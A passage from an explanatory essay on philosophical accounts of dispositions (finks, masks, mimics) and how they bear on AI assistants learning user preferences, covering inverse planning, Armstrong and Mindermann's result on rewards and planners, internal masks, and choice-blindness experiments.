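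The harder problem is how to measure the proportion of drops that break the glass. There are infinitely many ways to drop it, and infinitely many may break it while infinitely many don't, so getting a percentage requires weighting the cases rather than just counting them. If cases that resemble the actual situation get most of the weight, then so do cases where the sorcerer is present, and his glass is no longer fragile. If all sorts of surroundings count equally, the glass is as fragile as its duplicates.

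Vetter has also proposed defining dispositions without a stimulus. On her account, a disposition to break is a kind of possibility. A fragile thing can break, and it does so in enough of the relevant cases, whatever sets it off. This means we don't have to decide whether twisting counts as a test of fragility. The account is less suited to preference, because preferring tea to coffee is more than being able to drink tea. The relevant cases have to include coffee as an alternative, which reintroduces a stimulus.

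### Causal models

Two recent accounts use the mathematics of causal models. Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, takes the example of a buoyant object tied to a weight. Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the arrow means "depends on":

rises ⇐ buoyant × in liquid × (1 − tied to weight)

If "buoyant" is 1 and "tied to weight" is 0, this reduces to "rises ⇐ in liquid". Friend proposes that something is buoyant exactly when this short equation is a special case of the true one and holds because of the right kind of process. The weight can stay in the full equation, so the account allows for masks, and holding "buoyant" fixed deals with finks. The process requirement excludes an object that rises only because it reacts chemically with the liquid. Friend also notes that a buoyant object on a rope still pulls on the rope. Similarly, a shopper who can't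 find unscented detergent may ask an assistant for it, and a record of her purchases would miss this. The account's drawback is that someone must first identify the right process from clear cases, and Tony's refusals of pepperoni came from three different processes.

Gebharter and Fischer (2019), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, require only that bringing about the stimulus should raise the probability of the response in at least one set of circumstances c:

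P(r | do(s, c)) > P(r | do(c))

Here "do" means that somebody sets the facts by intervening, rather than merely observing them. Packed glass is fragile because dropping it makes breaking more likely in some circumstances without the packing. The account also has two surprising results. Styrofoam counts as fragile, since hitting it makes it more likely to break when the Hater is around, and the dead wire on the electro-fink counts as having been disposed to conduct all along. Gebharter and Fischer accept both results and regard finks as a kind of mask.

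Requiring only one favourable set of circumstances is too low a standard for preferences. When there is no coffee, offering tea makes nearly anyone more likely to drink it. Requiring that coffee also be available wouldn't help, because even devoted coffee drinkers might take the tea if the coffee cost fifty pounds.

The table applies each account to the sorcerers. "Yes" means the account matches the ordinary verdict that the glass is fragile and the block isn't.

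| Account | Toughened glass (fink) | Coated glass (mask) | Block and diamond floor (mimic) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed analysis | Yes | Only with "uncoated" added to the stimulus | Only with a standard process added to the response | The answer about masks conflicts with intrinsicness |
| Simple analysis, with fragility as breaking when nothing interferes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dispositions depend on surroundings, and chancy glasses don't fit |
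| Exact stimulus | Yes, if the description excludes the spell | Yes, if it excludes the coating | Yes, if it excludes the moving floor | Achilles' heels |
| Suitable proportion | Yes, if such cases carry little weight | Same | Same | No agreed way to weight the cases |
| Possibility | As for proportion | Same | Same | Same, and no place for the rejected option |
| Structural equations | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the right process | Someone must identify the process first |
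| Causal Bayes net | Yes, as a mask | Yes | No | One favourable set of circumstances is enough |

### Tea in 80 situations out of 100

The proportion view looks like the easiest of these to turn into software, since software already counts choices. Suppose that Nadia would pick tea over coffee in 80 of 100 varied situations. For everyday purposes that is surely enough to say that she prefers tea. Suppose also that the other 20 situations are all early mornings, when she always picks coffee, and that she picks tea at every other time. If m is the share of early mornings in the list, then

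tea score = 0 × m + 1 × (1 − m) = 1 − m

With 20 mornings on the list, Nadia's score is 80 per cent. If someone else had written the list and included 60, her score would be 40 per cent, and she would count as preferring coffee without having changed.

So it matters who chooses the 100. People roughly agree about glasses, because most have in mind falls from tables and knocks in the sink. There is no similar agreement about drinks. Manley and Wasserman let the context determine what matters, and for an assistant the most sensible context is its job. If it orders for Nadia's breakfast meetings, the list should be mostly mornings. If it does her weekly shopping, the list should cover the whole week. Her score then describes what she prefers in the situations this assistant handles, so a designer who copied it into another product could easily misjudge her preferences.

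Using Nadia's last 100 recorded drinks does not avoid the question, because she buys coffee by card at the station and makes tea in her own kitchen, where nothing records it. If 90 of the recorded drinks are from early mornings, her tea score is 10 per cent. A designer who knows the time of each purchase can correct for this by scoring mornings and other times separately and weighting the two results 20 to 80, which gives 80 per cent again. The correction works only if the log records times and includes some drinks from later in the day. If Nadia never bought a drink after nine o'clock, no weighting could recover her taste for tea.

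Her tastes also affect which situations get into the log. She may avoid a café because its tea is bad, so the log won't show what she would order there. From 50 purchases at the same counter on similar Tuesdays, a designer can learn a lot about what she buys there on Tuesdays but little about the other situations on the list.

Even a fair list would lose information when reduced to a score. Nadia's 80 per cent could equally belong to someone who picks tea with a probability of 0.8 at any time of day. Hájek's two glasses differ in the same way, since one is chancy all over and the other has a strong spot. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula turns 80 per cent into a utility gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of tea. An assistant that applied this gap at all hours would wrongly order tea for Nadia every morning. It would do better to store what she picks in each kind of situation.

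### A profile built from questionnaire answers

Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, propose storing ethical preferences in roughly this way. They focus on what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls soft ethics, which concerns how people behave within the limits of the law. Their examples are small decisions that a personal assistant might make for its user, such as whether to switch off an ad blocker for an independent newspaper or offer the user's earlier appointment to a man in a wheelchair.

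The profile comes from a questionnaire. In one scenario, you are about to leave a post office when the machine that manages the queue breaks down. A disorderly line forms, and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. Do you stop and help? In another, you see trees with ripe fruit in a private park. The gate is open and nobody is around. Do you go in and take a piece of fruit? After answering, you rate each of four possible reasons from 1 to 5: consequences for others, consequences for yourself, social norms, and your own experience.

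The person who designs the questionnaire, whom Donati and colleagues call the surveyor, also writes a description that users don't see. It lists yes-or-no features of the setting. For the park these are that it is private property, that nobody is watching, that there is a barrier to entry, that the barrier isn't in use, and that there is something desirable inside. The surveyor scores each action on the same four reasons. These are the example scores that Donati and colleagues give:

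| | Others | Self | Norms | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor: taking a fruit | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Surveyor: leaving the fruit | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| User who takes a fruit | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Surveyor: helping the clerk | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| User who helps the clerk | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The system keeps an answer only if the user's reasons are similar enough to the surveyor's. To measure the similarity, it takes the smaller of the two scores for each reason and adds these up, then divides by the sum of the larger ones. For the user who takes a fruit, this is (1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9/12, or 0.75. The example requires more than 0.7, so the system stores a disposition:

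(park setting, {take, leave}) ↦ take

In general, a disposition maps a setting and a set of available actions to one of those actions. Here, "take" stands for the surveyor's four scores, so the disposition can carry over to other actions with similar scores. The user's own scores serve only to check the answer.

The post office example shows how much depends on this check. Donati and colleagues present the woman who helps the clerk as someone who would probably help in similar situations. But her similarity to the surveyor's scores is (5 + 2 + 2 + 1) / (5 + 2 + 4 + 5) = 10/16, or 0.625. With the cut-off from the fruit example, the system would discard her answer and learn nothing about her, although she said clearly that she would help. Designers can choose a looser cut-off, and Donati and colleagues allow for one that accepts every answer. Still, it seems odd to ignore what she would do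 just because her reasons differ from the surveyor's.

The mapping has an advantage over a single score because it could store that Nadia takes coffee in the morning and tea later on, without averaging the two. It also allows for people whose choices depend on what else is available and so fit no fixed ranking, such as someone who takes the apple from an apple, a peach and a pear, but the peach when there is no pear.

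The profile is difficult to apply to a setting it doesn't include, and Donati and colleagues don't commit to one method. The assistant could do nothing, act at random, or use the stored setting that differs in the fewest features. Counting features treats them all as equally important, but the paper's discussion suggests that they aren't. Donati and colleagues imagine a version of the park with fruit rotting on the ground, and expect that this one change might lead some people who had refused to take a fruit to take one.

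Nobody has yet tried the model on users. Donati and colleagues generated no data for the paper, and the questionnaires based on it are still to come. People have answered an earlier questionnaire with thirteen scenarios, including these two, but it lacks the hidden descriptions that the model needs. So there is no evidence yet about whether a stored profile predicts what people do in a real post office, or whether they would approve of how an assistant used it.

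### One missing condition

Donati and colleagues know about finks, masks and mimics, but they keep a version of the simple analysis because, they write, "we luckily can assume" that the stimulus includes all the relevant enabling conditions. This is again the strategy of getting specific. They cite Manley and Wasserman for it, although Manley and Wasserman reject it.

One of Donati and colleagues' own examples tests the assumption that their list of features is complete. They describe a kind person who is overwhelmed and unsupported at work, and who reacts to people with frustration or detachment. Suppose the woman who said she would help the clerk walks into the post office after a day like that. The setting has all four features they list: a public service, readiness to leave, a broken queue system and a chaotic situation. She walks out without helping. If the list were complete, it would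 follow that she isn't disposed to help. Donati and colleagues would rather say that something interfered with a disposition she still has, and they suggest that a more detailed model could allow for this. That is a natural reply, but it means admitting that the list was incomplete. Someone might object that stress is part of her and doesn't interfere from outside, but the same problem would arise if she didn't help because she was holding a sleeping toddler.

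The mask does more damage if she fills in the questionnaire on her bad day, because she says she would walk past the clerk and the profile records her as someone who doesn't help. The check on her reasons may not catch the mistake, and it could even remove a useful clue. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier version of the model that relied on a "moral oracle", a filter for inconsistent answers that had not yet been built. The filter was supposed to reject, for example, an answer from a person who wouldn't help the clerk but gave a 4 to the consequences for others. That person may have been careless with the form, or she may be a helpful person whom something is preventing from helping, in which case the system should ask her what is stopping her.

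Adding "the user is under stress" to the list would address this case, but other conditions, such as a sprained wrist or a train to catch, would soon need adding too. Each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible settings. The four features of the post office allow 16 settings, while 20 features would allow 1,048,576, far more than a questionnaire could cover.

Adding the feature also changes what the profile means. It would now contain one disposition to help when calm and another to walk past when stressed, and nothing would mark the second as the result of interference. Suppose that on another stressful day the assistant must decide whether to offer the man in the wheelchair her earlier appointment. She has nowhere else to be, and the assistant would make the exchange, so it would take her no effort. The assistant sees in the profile that she doesn't help people when stressed,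 so it keeps the appointment for her. But she had walked past the clerk because she was too tired to write out cards, and she would have been glad to let the man go first.

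## Preferences that choices hide: the dieter and the doughnut shop

The profile was wrong about the woman in the post office because it didn't represent her tiredness. A learner can do better if it has a model of what comes between wanting something and doing it. It can then look for the combination of wants and obstacles that best explains what a person did, and sometimes the best explanation is that the person wanted something they didn't choose.

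*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an early system of this kind. Most programs that learned preferences from behaviour at the time used something like the Boltzmann formula. Evans and colleagues objected that many mistakes are systematic, like those of the shopper abroad. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, a program that allows only for random mistakes will infer that he likes smoking. It would make the same error about someone who keeps clicking on posts she would rather not see.

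### Two walks to lunch

Their main example uses a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets out on the shortest path to the café, but it passes one of the doughnut shops, and she stops there and eats a doughnut. Her behavior is odd for someone who wanted a doughnut all along, because the other branch was closer to where she started, and just as odd for someone who wanted vegetables. Beth starts from the same place, takes a longer route that avoids temptation, and eats at the café.

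Evans and colleagues explain both walks with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. If k is 1 and a step is a day, she takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth 110/2, or $55, to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is about 3.44 and 100/31 is about 3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

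Food can work in the same way. Suppose that a doughnut is worth 10 when Alice eats it and costs her 8 one step later, while vegetables are worth 4 and then another 6. Without discounting, the totals are 2 for the doughnut and 10 for the vegetables. From her front door, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five:

doughnut: 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9

vegetables: 4/6 + 6/7 ≈ 1.52

So she sets off for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the café is still two steps away:

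doughnut: 10/1 − 8/2 = 6

vegetables: 4/3 + 6/4 ≈ 2.83

So she goes in, although only her distance from each meal has changed. Alice is a naive planner, who assumes at home that she will weigh the two meals the same way when she gets to the shop. Beth, a sophisticated planner, discounts as Alice does, but she predicts that she would change her mind near the shop, so she takes a route that avoids it.

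The program runs this model backwards, which is why researchers call the method inverse planning. (It is a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning.) It considers a large number of possible people, who differ in what each restaurant is worth to them, what they believe about which ones are open, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how noisy their choices are. For each possible person, it works out how likely she would be to walk the path that Alice walked, and then applies Bayes's rule:

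P(person | path) ∝ P(path | person) × P(person)

The last term is how probable that kind of person was before anyone saw the path. For Alice, the program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have kept walking.

Beth's walk has another explanation if the noodle shop is closed. She may have been heading there, not knowing it was shut, and settled for the café when she found out. Tony's case raised the same problem, because he thought Vesuvio was shut. The program keeps both explanations and gives each a probability.

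In the last example, one person goes to lunch three times. She eats doughnuts twice and vegetables at the café once, on the day she takes Beth's longer route. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A version without discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and must treat the café visit as noise.

### The human judges

The walkers were imaginary, so nobody could ask them what they wanted. Evans and colleagues instead compared the program's inferences about their preferences with those of people who saw the same walks.

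In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier walks that suggested the walker preferred the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second experiment, 31 people saw Alice's walk and 40 saw Beth's. They saw no earlier walks, were not told that the walker knew what was open, and wrote their own explanations. One wrote that Alice "did not know there was a closer location". Temptation ranked below false beliefs and plain preferences, and the people and the program agreed on the three most likely explanations for each walk.

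In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent of them inferred that the walker preferred the café. The program's figure was 59 per cent, but this closeness is weak evidence that the program judges as people do. The human figure has a margin of 7 points, which includes an even split, and it is the share of people who gave an answer, whereas the program's figure is the probability that the answer is right. The result counts against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the favourite, because about half of them didn't, but it can't show that they were correct. If people are too quick to see temptation in others, a program that agrees with them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

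### Leah and the two streets

A smaller example shows the inference at work. Leah is on a diet, and two streets lead from her home to her office, one of them past a doughnut shop. On hypothesis H1, she prefers doughnuts. On H2, she prefers vegetables but gives in when she passes the shop. A learner starts with a probability of 0.50 for each and uses these figures:

| | If H1 is true | If H2 is true |
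|---|---|---|
| Leah has to pass the shop and eats a doughnut | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Leah can use either street and takes the detour | 0.1 | 0.6 |

On Monday, roadworks close the other street, and she walks past the shop and eats a doughnut:

P(H2) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

On Tuesday both streets are open, and she takes the detour:

P(H2) = (0.47 × 0.6) / (0.47 × 0.6 + 0.53 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84

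Eating the doughnut makes little difference to the probabilities because both hypotheses predict it, but the detour makes a large difference because someone who just likes doughnuts has little reason to walk further to avoid them. If the roadworks came back, Leah would have to eat fifteen more doughnuts in a row before the probability of H2 fell below a half again.

The learner would do worse if Leah were naive, because she would take the street past the shop every morning, expecting to resist, and never take the detour. Each time she has a choice of streets and doesn't take the detour, the odds on H2 fall by more than half. Three such days would lower the probability of H2 from 0.84 to about 0.32. Alice's preference was easier to infer because she had passed up a closer doughnut shop on her way to the café.

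The answer also depends on the figures in the table. If the other street runs through a pleasant park, doughnut lovers might take it half the time. With 0.5 in place of 0.1, the detour would raise the probability of H2 only from 0.47 to 0.52. The learner could estimate these figures better from how often other people take detours, but that would require data on which of those people prefer doughnuts, and preferences are what the learner is meant to infer.

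### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't break this circle. They divide a person into two parts. Her reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. Her planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all her good sense, biases and mistakes. Her policy π is what she does in every situation, so

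p(R) = π

They assume that the learner already has her whole policy π, including what she would do in situations that never come up. In the terms used for the diners, it has all her dispositions to choose. Watching her for longer would therefore give it no new information. It still has to infer the planner p and the reward function R from π, and any reward function will fit, given the right planner. This is because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

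Some of the pairs that fit are easy to construct. Let R_π be a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Leah does and 0 to everything else. The table shows five pairs that produce her behaviour on Monday and Tuesday.

| Planner | Reward | Leah, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest reward | R_π | She wanted a doughnut on Monday and a detour on Tuesday, and got both. |
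| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit. |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −R_π | She did what she least wanted on both days. |
| Discounts the future | Vegetables above doughnuts | She gave in on Monday and avoided temptation on Tuesday. |
| The same planner in reverse | Doughnuts above vegetables | She wants to eat badly but works against herself, and gets her way only when she has to pass the shop. |

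Tony's utilities were ambiguous too, but this did no harm because every version favoured the same restaurant. The ambiguity about Leah matters a great deal to an assistant because the last two accounts imply opposite lunches. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its result fall short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

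### Why the simplest account is no help

Scientists usually favour the simplest theory that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't rule out the stranger accounts of Leah. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing, and their argument has four steps.

1. Applying a planner to a reward takes one short instruction, so any pair that fits can produce π with hardly any extra code. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than π itself.
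2. A few extra lines turn π into the rational, indifferent or anti-rational pair. For the rational one, the lines need only write a 1 beside whatever she does and then pick the largest number. These three pairs are therefore about as short as a pair can be.
3. A realistic pair has to contain more than π, because it separates her wants from her mistakes and so implies a size for every mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair has to imply how far each price was off.
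4. The reversed pair is the realistic one with two minus signs added, so it is almost exactly as long.

Suppose the program for π is 1,000 bits long, the rational pair's is 1,020 and the realistic pair's is 1,100. The standard way of favouring simplicity halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so the learner would consider the rational pair 2⁸⁰ times as probable as the realistic pair. Both pairs fit everything Leah does, so no observation of her could change those odds.

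The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, that individuals change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for separating wants from mistakes despite a very long search. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could always design one in which the realistic pair has the code "0". Even if the third step is wrong, the reversed pair remains, and it gets Leah's wants exactly backwards. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, and neither does requiring a simple reward or a simple planner, because each of the first three pairs in the table already has one trivial part.

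### Telling a hidden preference from a missing one

On the rational account, Leah had no preference for vegetables when she stood at the shop, while on the discounting account she had one that her craving hid. Both accounts imply the same behaviour in every possible situation, so no test of her behaviour can decide between them. The learner also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They see this as a case of Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". They add that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

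Evans and colleagues build their assumptions into the list of possible people. They assume that everyone on the list pursues what she wants and goes wrong only through discounting, false beliefs or noise, which excludes the indifferent and anti-rational planners. They also assume that a restaurant is worth the same to her wherever she is, which excludes a taste for doughnuts that changes from street to street. Finally, they take her preference to be her ranking before discounting. One could object that Alice prefers the doughnut when she is at the shop door, where it scores 6 and the vegetables score 2.83. Most people would probably accept all three assumptions for a choice of lunch. The last is harder to accept for an eighty-year-old who is spending her savings, since she may have good reason to put less weight on later years.

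Other evidence can help, but only with a further assumption. If Leah says on Monday afternoon that she wishes she had eaten a salad, a human listener learns a lot. In the formalism, though, speaking is another action, and an anti-rational planner could produce that sentence too. The learner has to assume that people are usually sincere about their regrets, which seems fairly safe and doesn't depend on any theory of discounting.

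Looking inside the person might help more. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player has a full house, and only one pair of cards would let her opponent beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls, so they compare hands. She may want the money, in which case she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she judges her chance from his confidence and calls if it is below a half. Her call fits either motive, but an observer who could see which procedure she used could tell them apart. To do that, the observer would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents her opponent, and that takes assumptions as well.

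A researcher can also choose the options more cleverly. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied games in which one player decides how much she and a passive stranger receive. If she picks 3 each over 5 for herself and 1 for him, she may be generous or she may dislike inequality. A choice between 3 each and 3 for her with 5 for him separates the motives, because a generous player takes the second and a player who dislikes inequality takes the first. Many earlier experiments divided a fixed total, so that giving more always narrowed the gap as well. Stanley and colleagues drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games, and compared 526 possible utility functions. A simple version of the kind they used is

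U = a × own payoff + b × other's payoff − c × amount behind − d × amount ahead

They found that most people give some weight to a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own. They also warn that if the function has no term for generosity, generous choices will look like a dislike of inequality.

Participants also predicted one another's choices. A model that assigns a probability to every combination of these weights, and updates it after each choice, matched their predictions better than each of over 15,000 models that sorted players into types. So people seem to make graded inferences about each other's motives. This is good progress on separating one want from another, but it does not overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the researchers specified in advance how wants lead to choices. Apart from noise, every player in the model takes the option worth more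 to her. A player who meant to be generous but grabbed the 5 whenever she saw it would look selfish in this model.

### Can a craving be a mask?

Leah's craving is part of her, whereas the packing was outside the glass and the foreign labels were outside the shopper. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside a thing can fink or mask that thing's dispositions. If it can't, the craving doesn't hide Leah's preference for vegetables at the shop door, because she doesn't have that preference there.

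Randolph Clarke (not the Clarke of the T-preferences) thinks that internal finks and masks are possible. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, describes two of Clarke's cases. The first is an internal fink: a strong man acquires a property that drains his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. The second is a mask, from a game of American football Clarke played when he was eight or nine. He broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He says he had the power to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball masked it.

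Sungho Choi objects that this reasoning would also allow absurd claims. Aluminium has the kind of structure that disposes metals to rust, but in damp air it quickly forms a layer of oxide that protects the metal underneath. If Clarke is right, we could say that aluminium is disposed to rust and masks the disposition itself. We could also say that a healthy bird is disposed to drop out of the sky because of its weight, and that its ability to fly masks this. Choi concludes that an internal obstacle removes the disposition.

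Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, describe Joon, who is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to milky drinks to avoid feeling ill. Joon is still intolerant, and the added enzyme masks the intolerance. Jim's body makes lactase by itself, but nobody would say that he is also intolerant and has an internal mask. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, explains such verdicts by saying that a disposition depends on an object's whole internal state. To call a glass fragile is to claim that a glass in that state would break when struck if nothing outside interfered. If a sorcerer enchants the glass in advance so that it turns rubbery when struck, he has changed its internal state, and Handfield thinks the glass is then non-fragile in an odd way.

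One might reply that the part of Leah that plans her meals prefers vegetables, even if Leah as a whole does not. Handfield and Bird agree that dispositions depend on which object one is describing. A pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but the same pile with a fail-safe device that drops control rods into it is not. They consider a similar reply about a man who makes mistakes in arithmetic. A pocket calculator with room for only ten digits may contain a processor that could add any numbers, so perhaps some component of the man's brain is disposed to add correctly. They answer that someone must still explain why that component, rather than the whole brain with its poor memory, determines which rule he is following. They call this the privileging problem.

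The privileging problem closely resembles the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. In both, there are many ways to divide a person into what she wants and what gets in her way, and her behaviour fits them all equally well. Leah's craving is a mask if it belongs to her planner, but something she wants if it belongs to her reward function.

Duration may also matter. Michael Fara, who also defends internal masks, describes someone who gets a stomach ache from lemons but has just drunk milk, which will prevent the ache for a while. Fara says this person is still disposed to get the ache, but would not be after an operation that permanently improved their digestion. Handfield and Bird have doubts about the milk but are willing to grant that a temporary internal mask is possible, such as drunkenness in a man who can normally add. They don't extend this to a permanently weak memory. Each of Leah's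 cravings lasts a few minutes, but her susceptibility to them may last all her life, so her case falls between the two. By Handfield and Bird's standard, a month of cravings caused by a new medicine could hide her preference, but a lifelong weakness for doughnuts would mean she has no such preference at the shop.

Choi also suggests that the boy was disposed to score on only some of his runs, and dropped the ball on one of the others. Similarly, when a coin lands tails, nothing has masked its disposition to land heads. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, accepts this for football but thinks drunkenness is better described as an internal obstacle. A learner can use this distinction between chance and an obstacle. If Leah ate doughnuts on random days, the Boltzmann formula might describe her well enough, but she eats them when she passes the shop, so the learner can look for a particular cause.

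Kittle tries to explain when internal masks are absurd and when they aren't, starting from how often a thing must respond to count as having a disposition. Suppose a bird counts as disposed to fly only if it would fly in at least 90 per cent of cases. A bird with that disposition would fall in at most 10 per cent, which few people would call a disposition to fall. But a boy might count as disposed to score if he would score on 30 per cent of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it on 20 per cent. He could have both dispositions, and the second would sometimes mask the first.

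When Leah has to pass the shop, she resists one time in five. A low standard makes sense for touchdowns, because even the best players score only some of the time, but there seems to be no reason to apply one to lunch. Judged only by these lunches, then, she doesn't seem to prefer vegetables. But suppose we count all her lunches, and out of 100 she passes the shop before 25, gives in 20 times and eats vegetables the other 80. She can then count both as preferring vegetables at lunch and as prone to give in near the shop. Like Nadia's taste for tea, her hidden preference depends on which situations are on the list.

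### Wanting both

Lauren Ashwell also defends internal masks. One of her examples is a berry with poisonous flesh and an indigestible skin. It is harmless if someone swallows it whole, but peeling it seems to expose a poison that was already there rather than make the berry poisonous.

Ashwell's account of desire suggests another way to understand the dieter. *Desires and dispositions* (Ashwell, 2009) describes a person who wants coffee because she loves the taste but also wants to refrain so she can sleep. Ashwell argues that a single object can have conflicting dispositions, and that a person with conflicting desires is disposed to act in conflicting ways. Her paper *Conflicts of desire* appeals to the common experience of feeling pulled in different directions by one's wants.

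On this reading, Leah has two desires rather than a single preference hidden by a craving. She wants the doughnut and she wants to keep to her diet, and she has both desires at home as well as at the shop. Her desire for the doughnut masks her desire to diet on Monday, and the reverse happens on Tuesday. This would explain why she might regret the doughnut on Monday and still feel a pang on the detour. She fully wants the doughnut, whereas Schwitzgebel's dieter may only half-want his cake. A learner that tried to find out which desire was the real one would be making a mistake, because both are real.

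Handfield and Bird's objection applies here too. If a man who adds wrongly because of his poor memory has one disposition to give the right answer and another to give the wrong one, he seems to be following two rules at once. We then need to explain which disposition matters and why. Ashwell's view works better for desires than for arithmetic, because people often want two incompatible things but don't normally follow two incompatible rules of addition. But an assistant that has to order one lunch must compare the opposed desires, which requires some way to determine how much each should count.

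We could ask Leah what she wants, but her answer may depend on when we ask. You can find out whether you believe there is coffee in the cupboard by thinking about the cupboard. Ashwell argues in her thesis that finding out whether you want the coffee also requires noticing how you feel. If that is right, Leah could say "salad" at breakfast and "doughnut" outside the shop and report her feelings accurately both times.

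### What to write down about Leah

Suppose an assistant orders Leah's food and suggests her route to work. If its designer sided with Clarke, it would record a preference for vegetables and a craving that usually hides this preference near the shop. If its designer sided with Choi and Handfield, it would record only what she does in each situation, with no hidden preference: she orders vegetables from home, takes the detour when both streets are open, and buys a doughnut when she has to pass the shop. On Ashwell's view, the assistant should record two desires, the circumstances in which each prevails, and anything Leah has said about which she would like to prevail.

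If the assistant only had to predict what Leah will eat, the second record would be enough. Choi gives an example of why people often need no more than this. If every grain of rice turned out to contain a poison mixed with its own antidote, rice would be as safe to eat as ever, so a cook would not need to know about the poison. Someone about to breed rice without the antidote would. An assistant that chooses Leah's route is more like the breeder, because it can remove the obstacle and has to know what she would do then. The second record happens to contain the answer for Leah, since it includes her detours and the lunches she orders from home, but it would not for a dieter who passed the shop every day and never ordered ahead.

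The records differ most when Leah messages the assistant from outside the shop and asks it to order her a doughnut. The first record gives the assistant a reason to check whether she means it. The second gives it no reason to think this request reflects what she wants any less than the salad she ordered from home did. With the third, it could follow whatever she said at breakfast about mornings like this one. The first record is also risky, because if Leah gave up her diet over the weekend, the assistant would question every doughnut she ordered.

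## Preferences that change when they are tested

Asking Leah about every doughnut might also change what she wants. If the assistant asks her each morning whether she is sure, she may go back to her diet, or she may get annoyed and start defending doughnuts. Either way, the assistant would record preferences that its own questions had helped to create. A question like this is a fink, because it creates or removes the preference it is meant to detect. Making a choice or getting a recommendation might do the same.

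### The face on the other card

Some of the best evidence comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six, he had used a hidden card to swap in the photograph they had not chosen.

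People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Counting everyone who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. Even people who had unlimited time and saw pairs of quite different faces noticed no more than 27 per cent at the time. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swaps choice blindness.

Independent raters found people's explanations for choosing the swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face in their hand, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others praised the smile of the woman they had picked while holding a picture of a solemn one. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas that supermarket shoppers had chosen, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.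 They noticed no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

A sincere explanation of a choice is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems. But failing to notice that the chosen option was swapped doesn't show that a person's preference has changed, since they may not have been paying attention.

### Whether the false choice lasts

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between pairs of faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. The participants then chose from the same pairs again, without any swaps. They repeated their original choice 93.3 per cent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6 per cent of the time after a swap. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8 per cent, so they chose the face they had first rejected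 more often than their original choice.

At the end, participants rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. They rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the rejected one after ordinary choices, but only 0.2 points higher after swaps, mostly because the rejected face's rating had risen.

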